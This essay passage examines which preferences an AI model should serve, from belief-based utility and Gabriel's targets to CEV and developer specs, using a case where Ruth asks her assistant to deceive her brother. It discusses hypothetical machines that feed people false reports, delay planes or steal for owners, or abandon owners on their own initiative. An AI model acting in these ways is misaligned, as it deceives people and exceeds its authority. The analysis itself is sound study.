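Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. Suppose one person in ten has this goal and the rest don't care about the environment. If people with the goal are 81 times as likely to be like Anna as people without it, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.9 that she has it. Let the utility function of someone with the goal be 1 if the environment is in good condition and 0 if it isn't, and that of someone without it always be 0. Anna's memories of her reading and travels imply only a 20% chance that the environment is in good condition.

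| What happens | True condition | Chance of good condition, from her memories | $U_a$ | $H_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her information is accurate | Bad | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| The environment recovers and she never hears | Good | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| The environment recovers and she hears | Good | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| A machine feeds her false good news | Bad | 0.95 | 0 | 0.86 |

A machine that maximised $U_a$ would restore the environment and have no reason to tell Anna. One that maximised $H_a$ would do whatever best improved her memories, so it would send her false reports if that took fewer resources than restoring the environment, just as the machine that maximised Ruth's estimate painted over the cracks in the dam. If Forrester is right, the machine would have to restore the environment and make sure Anna knew.

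The formulas also differ on whether events after a person's death count. $h$ includes everything that happens after the person dies, so $U_a$ for a living grandfather is higher if his grandson will later inherit. $H_a$ depends only on what his brain contained while he was alive, so nothing the listener does afterwards can change it.

Oesterheld admits that $H_a$ doesn't measure belief very well. A person's body may contain information that she can't consult, and people also reason badly from what they know. In one example, Bob's information implies a 0.01% chance that he will die in a car crash within a year, but he is sure he drives better than average and puts the chance at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although a lottery winner's pleasure fades even when she still knows she won.

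The expectation in Anna's case depends on how often brains like hers occur in worlds where the environment is in good condition. If machines often sent people false reports, memories of good news would be weaker evidence, and her score would fall even though she felt just as cheerful. The formula therefore also has the odd result that a widespread policy of deception scores lower than a single lie.

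Like Russell's sum, $U_a$ needs a common scale for different people's utilities, a difficulty Oesterheld sets aside. It is also unclear which patterns have preferences at all. niplav (2023) points out that if behaviour is the only test, every physical system has preferences, and a system at rest seems to have fulfilled them. Oesterheld hopes that meaningless patterns will mostly match utility functions that value every history equally, and so won't affect any decision. Whether they do depends on the priors, which he says are ultimately subjective.

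### Reasons to respect a preference anyway

A listener who thinks the grandfather can no longer gain or lose anything may still have reasons to report his wish, some of which concern other people. Tomasik notes that lying usually turns out badly, and that everyone benefits from a society that honours dying wishes. These reasons would be weaker if the listener were certain that nobody would ever find out.

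Tomasik then asks whether ignoring the wish would be wrong apart from its effects. He wants his own preferences about the world to come true, not just to believe they have, and he sees no good reason to treat other people's preferences differently. So he leans towards thinking it would be wrong, but he isn't certain. One objection is that a dead man is no longer there to be wronged. The reply is that the listener wrongs the man who was alive and trusted him, even though the act comes after his death.

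In another of Tomasik's examples, this time not involving death, a friend takes a shower and leaves you alone with a diary marked "Private - Do Not Read". A hedonist can object to reading it because you might get caught, or because the habit would do harm in the long run. Someone who thinks preferences matter in themselves can object just because your friend doesn't want you to read it. Neither has to show that your friend's life would go worse.

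The strength of the reason to respect a preference therefore doesn't depend only on whether satisfying it benefits the person. If the unrestricted theory is true, the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit, but a doctor deciding whom to treat would hardly take that into account. Kagan's wish would give you little reason to make the number of atoms prime, even if you could do it by pressing a button. But your friend's wish gives you a strong reason not to read her diary, even if it is doubtful that she benefits, probably because the diary is hers to control. If so, the reason comes from her authority over her own affairs and not from the value of satisfying preferences in general. Someone who agreed with Dworkin that external preferences should be left out of the total could accept this reason too.

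Another problem with treating every unseen preference as a reason is that there are so many. Far more people have died than are now alive, and many of the dead had firm views about how later generations should live. The living also have countless preferences they never think about, such as Tomasik's example of not wanting to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk. If each of these counted whenever it was satisfied, most of a person's welfare might consist of things she had never thought about. Tomasik suggests that these preferences may reduce to a few basic ones, such as not being hurt or frightened, but doesn't settle how to count them.

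People often confuse reasons that concern others with judgments about what is good for someone. Some who refused the experience machine cited responsibilities to others, or a girlfriend who would be sad, although the question was only about their own good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect the same thing happens when people compare a real life with an identical simulated one, because the real life also helps other people. Singer once argued that killing a person painlessly is wrong partly because it frustrates their preference to go on living. He now thinks only conscious experiences matter in themselves.

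An assistant that manages Ruth's files could face the diary case every day. It can leave her private letters closed because she asked it to, without having to decide whether she would be worse off if it read them without her knowing.

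## Which preferences should be the target

Suppose a doctor has told Ruth's brother that he needs heart surgery. He understands the risks of having the operation and of putting it off, and he has decided to wait. Ruth thinks he is making a terrible mistake. She asks her assistant to change his mind secretly by writing to him as a fellow patient who nearly died from waiting, and not to mention complications. She wants nothing for herself, only for him to live.

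Even if the assistant knew exactly what Ruth wants, it would still need a rule for whether to do it. Gabriel distinguishes six things an assistant could serve, mostly considering the case of one person and one machine.

| Target | What the assistant does | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It sends the messages just as she described them |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | It tries to get him to the operating table, and changes her plan if the plan would fail |
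| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It looks at how she has treated him before |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It asks what she would want if she knew all the medical facts and how he would react |
| Interests | What is best for her | It considers whether the secret could ruin her relationship with him |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | It asks whether she is entitled to trick him |

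Her brother matters in his own right only in the last row. In the other rows, he matters because Ruth cares about him or because his reaction would affect her.

### Everything one user wants

The best argument for serving all of a user's preferences is that most people care about their families and would rather not hurt strangers, so a machine that does what they want will treat others about as well as they do. Serving every preference also leaves people in charge of their own lives, and developers don't have to decide which wishes deserve respect.

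Ruth's request shows that this can go wrong even when the user is loving. Suppose she believes that surgery would add 10 to her brother's well-being. An honest letter has a 20% chance of persuading him and the secret campaign has a 70% chance, but there is a 10% chance that he discovers the campaign, which would lower her own well-being by 10. If her caring factor for him is $C$, the letter is worth $2C$ to her and the campaign $7C - 1$. By this calculation, the assistant should deceive him if $C$ is above 0.2 and write the honest letter if she cares less than that. The caring factor measures how much she wants him to do well by her own estimate, but it doesn't limit how she may bring that about.

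A defender can reply that most people also dislike lying to their relatives, and that a good model of Ruth would include this. But Ruth has asked for the lie, which is fairly strong evidence that her fear for him outweighs her dislike of lying.

Users who care little about others are a more obvious problem. Russell imagines a robot whose owner has an official dinner on her wedding anniversary. The robot frees her evening by delaying the other guest's plane. A scrupulous owner wouldn't want this, but one indifferent to others would, and her robot might go on to steal for her. Designers could forbid the robot to break the law, but Russell doubts this would be enough, because a capable machine would look for loopholes, as companies do with tax rules.

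Gabriel has further objections when the machine learns its user's wants from her behaviour. Besides leaving out emergencies and other situations that people rarely meet, revealed preferences have no obvious authority. Gabriel gives three reasons for doubt:

- People prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience, or because they want to hurt themselves.
- They have preferences about how others behave, including about their sex lives, and some want others to suffer.
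- They adapt to hardship. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's remark that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone luckier.

The last reason also applies to Ruth's brother. If he is refusing surgery because years of bad care have led him to expect little from hospitals, his choice may be a poor guide to what he deserves. That would be a reason to offer him better care, but it would hardly justify his sister tricking him.

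### Each person's self-regarding preferences, added up

A machine could instead add up only what each person wants for their own life. The attraction is that nobody's life gets more weight because others love them, or less because others hate them. The total would exclude Ruth's wish for her brother's health but include his own wishes about his body.

Suppose the secret campaign would succeed, his preference for waiting is worth 2, and his objection to being manipulated is worth 5. The campaign then scores −7 and the machine refuses. Most people would want this answer, but it depends on which preferences the machine counts. Ruth and four other relatives may each feel relief worth 3 if he has the operation. If the machine counts those feelings, as Ng would, their total of 15 outweighs the −7 and it deceives him. It would also deceive him more readily if it ignored wrongs that people never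 discover.

Another objection is that the machine gives no weight to Ruth's concern, so it has no reason to help her write an honest letter to her brother either. One reply is that Chang's rule counts convictions that guide a person's own conduct. Ruth writes the letter in her own time, and her brother can throw it away.

A machine that adds up everyone's preferences has no special reason to serve its owner. In Russell's example, a robot leaves its hungry owner to help people in Somalia. The robot's reasoning may be correct, but if nobody will buy such robots, companies won't build any, and people in Somalia will get no help either. Russell suggests that a robot could be loyal to its owner in proportion to what she paid. He adds that society could compensate owners when it wants their robots elsewhere, and that robots would coordinate so that they didn't all go to Somalia at once.

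The simplest way to make a robot loyal to its owner is to give her preferences extra weight, but a weight large enough to keep it working for her would also make it dangerous to other people. Suppose an hour of the robot's work is worth 1 to her and 50 to someone without clean water. The robot keeps working for her only if it weighs her preferences more than 50 times as heavily as a stranger's. With that weight, it would also take something worth 49 to a stranger in order to gain 1 for her.

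Human employees avoid this difficulty because they treat helping and harming differently. A cook may spend the evening making one family's dinner although others are hungrier, but may not steal the ingredients from next door. The same partial loyalty would let a robot spend its effort on its owner while limiting what it may do to other people. People who can afford a robot would still get more help. As with unequal access to doctors and lawyers, that is an argument for taxes or public robots, and doesn't require each household's robot to leave to help needier people.

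### Harm to others as a limit

John Stuart Mill stated the best-known version of such a limit in 1859. Gabriel summarises this harm principle as the view that people should be free to act as they wish unless doing so would harm someone else. He likes that it lets a person direct the machine within a constraint. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Gabriel and many colleagues, takes up the same limit. It describes alignment as a relationship among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and calls an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant that disproportionately favoured society at its user's expense would therefore also be misaligned.

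How the principle applies to Ruth's request depends on what counts as harm. If harm is measured only by her brother's health, a successful operation that lengthens his life does him none. Mill, however, held that a man's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for overriding his will. He allowed one sort of exception. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall in the river. If he knows the bridge is risky and chooses to cross, others may only warn him. Ruth's brother knows about the risk, so on Mill's view Ruth may argue with him but may not trick him.

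The harm principle doesn't help much with some of the preferences that make value learning difficult. It concerns harm to people, so it doesn't protect a forest that nobody lives in. It also gives a machine no way to choose among options that harm nobody. Gabriel thinks a target based on moral principles could take account of nature, animals and people not yet born, but it would need principles beyond Mill's.

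### What people would want if they knew more

People often regret choices they made in ignorance, and most are glad when a friend stops them from crossing a bridge they didn't know was unsafe. A machine that served informed preferences would try to prevent such mistakes. Gabriel points out that it couldn't rely on observation alone, because it would need to correct the preferences it observed. The correction wouldn't remove every bad wish, since a sadist can be well informed. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational person would also choose worthwhile ends, and wouldn't spend a lifetime counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which ends reason requires, so a designer who followed them would have to choose between their views.

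In the sibling case, the result depends on whose preferences the machine idealises. With better information, Ruth might learn that the operation is riskier than she thought and drop the plan, while her brother might choose surgery. If the machine idealises his preferences, it could then treat the fake patient as a way of giving him what he really wants. Nobody could check this, because the informed brother doesn't exist. A defender of idealisation can answer that the informed brother would also have views about how people should persuade him, and would prefer honesty. He probably would, but a machine that already has a confident estimate of his real wishes may have little reason to ask him.

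Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended this idea from one person to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He began with a choice between two boxes. You want the diamond and think it is in box A, but it is in box B. Your decision is to take A, but in another sense you want B, and he called this your volition. The full proposal has three stages:

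1. The machine predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further in the company of others.
2. It keeps track of how uncertain these predictions are and how confused the resulting wishes would be.
3. It acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and no strong disagreement opposes them.

The best argument for Yudkowsky's proposal is that it doesn't fix present-day morality in place. Someone writing a machine's goals in 1700 might have included slavery, and we probably hold some views that our descendants will find just as bad. Yudkowsky also wanted to give people no reason to fight over who writes the goals, so he would extrapolate the preferences of everyone alive.

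Yudkowsky's proposal responds in two ways to people who wish to exclude others. Someone who thinks that only her own nation's wishes should count would have her wishes extrapolated along with everybody else's, and her hostility might disappear if it rests on false beliefs or on never having met the people she dislikes. If it survived, the people she wanted to exclude would object, and Yudkowsky wrote that the process should be slow to say yes and should listen carefully for "no". Suppose 90 people out of 100 would still want to exile the other ten after extrapolation. A sum of preferences might send the ten away, but under Yudkowsky's rule their strong objection should prevent it.

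But the same rule can protect an exclusion that already exists. If the ten are in exile and want to return, the 90 would object strongly, and the machine would leave things as they are. The rule therefore favours people who like the present arrangement. The definition also doesn't specify how strong a minority's objection must be, and if the threshold is low, the machine may do almost nothing. Babies and animals have few wishes about how the world should go that the machine could extrapolate, so their protection depends largely on whether adults would come to care about them.

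Computing "what we would want" is also a problem. People's views change with the order in which they hear arguments and the company they keep, so the question may have many answers. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested letting a person look at the result and veto it. He later wrote that nobody should attempt the scheme with the first very powerful AI they build. The scheme was never a rule for household assistants, and it gives Ruth's assistant no practical guidance.

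### Standards suited to the machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the search for the right set of preferences starts from a mistake. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values as they go along. Preferences also change with time and context, so there may be no settled ranking for a machine to match. They would instead align a machine with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as tutor or general assistant, and have everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate them.

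Some rankings may also have gaps. Suppose Ruth's brother has no preference between surgery ($A$) and waiting ($B$), even after long thought. A hospital nearer home then offers the same operation. This option, $A^+$, is clearly better than $A$. If he had been indifferent at the start, then

$$U(A) = U(B) \quad\text{and}\quad U(A^+) > U(A), \quad\text{so}\quad U(A^+) > U(B),$$

and he should now choose surgery. Many people in his position would remain torn. In that case no single utility function describes him, and a machine that fits one anyway will credit him with a preference he doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that give each option several scores, or a range.

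They also object to how developers use ratings. A rater who is told to choose the less harmful answer applies that standard even if she personally prefers the other answer. Developers confuse the standard with her own preferences when they treat her judgment as a record of everything she wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues' dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, is a clear example.

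Judging an assistant by the standards of its role gives a fairly direct answer to Ruth's request. Good human assistants write letters and find specialists for their employers, but they don't pretend to be patients to steer a relative into hospital. Her brother would also have a say in those standards because they affect him. Gabriel considers a test from the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. The test supports the same answer, because hardly anyone who might turn out to be the brother would agree to let assistants deceive people at a sister's request. A few might want their families to be able to trick them into treatment, and the standards could let them agree to that in advance.

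**Roles can have bad standards.** In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the 219 doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% of doctors in a similar survey preferred to tell them. An assistant built to match the medical standards of 1961 would have helped families keep the diagnosis from patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that doctors set that standard without negotiating it with patients. This reply is good in principle, but it makes an assistant's standards depend on the negotiation. Nobody has tried to hold one among a billion users, and people who are poor, very young or not yet born would have little power in it.

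People negotiate to get what they want, so preferences still matter in a negotiation, but their role is different. Ruth can offer her wishes as reasons for a general rule, and others can reject those reasons. If preferences are summed instead, her wishes become quantities that can outweigh her brother's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis. Their case against treating preferences as the whole target is stronger than their account of how billions of people would agree on a replacement.

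### What developers have written down

AI companies have begun to publish standards for their assistants, although the companies have the final say over them. Anthropic published the current framework for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in January 2026. The framework distinguishes a model's "principals", whose instructions the model should follow, from third parties, whose interests it should weigh. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should attend to a user's immediate request, her deeper goals, her unstated standards and her long-term well-being. It should also respect her right to decide matters "within their own life and purview".

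Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect others. Claude may likewise work for one user, but there are limits on what it may do for that user when the user's wishes conflict with other people's well-being.

Whether to have heart surgery is the brother's decision, not Ruth's. If Claude wrote to him posing as a fellow patient, it would be lying to someone it was dealing with, which Askell and Carlsmith say it should basically never do. The case is less clear if Claude only drafts the message and Ruth sends it. Askell and Carlsmith's honesty rules cover Claude's own assertions, so they would treat the draft as a question about harm. Their example is helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm, but Ruth hopes to help the brother. Claude would have to weigh how likely and severe the harm is, whether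 it can be reversed, and whether the person affected has consented. The brother hasn't consented and nobody can undo an operation, so Claude should probably decline and offer to help with an honest letter, though another reader could weigh these factors differently.

Claude should consider harms to society and to "non-human beings", among others, and the values it should balance include the welfare of all sentient creatures. It therefore has some reason to avoid damage that no user will ever see. Askell and Carlsmith list these values in no particular order and don't assign them weights.

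OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI published the current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

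On informed preferences, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. The passage is about users, but the same reasoning would protect Ruth's brother from an assistant that was sure he would eventually agree to surgery. In March, OpenAI had also argued in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models should not pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative, which rules out the robot that leaves for Somalia.

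The rules on unseen consequences became weaker in one way and stronger in another. Users can now override the principle that models should control and report their side effects, which they couldn't do before. But a new rule that users can't override requires models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz regrets the first change. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Ruth's request is such a case, because she has good motives and her brother might well be better off.

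Writing down a standard doesn't ensure that a model meets it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements the developers had published about how their models should behave. A program generated test prompts for each statement, and the developers' own models judged the answers, which is a lenient test because a model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In one case, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees although OpenAI's rules call for rational optimism. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the figure doesn't describe current assistants.

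### Learning values as well as preferences

Some critics want machines to learn the values behind people's choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a list of preferences doesn't separate what someone lastingly values from a passing urge or the effects of social pressure. They call for "thick" models that represent values explicitly, so that a machine can apply those values in new situations. Kazeev and Phan also want something firmer than preferences, but they would set a fixed minimum rather than have machines learn it from people.

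Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) offer a method in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. For each value $v$, the machine learns a scoring function $A_v(x)$, which measures how well option $x$ serves that value. A person's value system is a set of weights $w_v$, and she ranks options by

$$\sum_v w_v\,A_v(x).$$

The method assumes that people in a society roughly share the scoring functions but differ in their weights. It sorts people into groups with similar weights rather than averaging everyone together. That grouping would help with problems such as the chatbot that stopped mentioning the Pell Grant. The researchers tested the method on real data about travel choices, which is a modest test because those choices don't raise questions like whether to deceive a relative. A 2026 follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective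 Reinforcement Learning*, extends the method to sequences of decisions.

Another approach is to ask people directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an assistant should respond to contentious requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked participants what mattered in making such a choice, and they then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. The study shows that people can accept such a process, but not that an assistant trained on the result would behave better.

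An explicit value system would make the disagreement between Ruth and her brother easier to see. Suppose they both give each plan the same scores, from 0 to 10, for his safety and for his control over his own life.

| | Safety | Control over his own life | Ruth's total (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Her brother's total (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret campaign | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
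| Honest letter | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

A machine that had learned only Ruth's preferences could infer that she favours the campaign. If it had learned both value systems, it could also infer that she isn't malicious, that she and her brother agree on the facts, and that they differ over how much his independence matters. Explaining this to Ruth might do more to change her mind than refusing her request. But the weights don't determine whose total should decide. The sum of the two totals favours the letter by 13.6 to 10.8, but including enough relatives with Ruth's weights would reverse that result. To protect her brother whatever his relatives want, the machine also needs a rule that decisions about his body are his.
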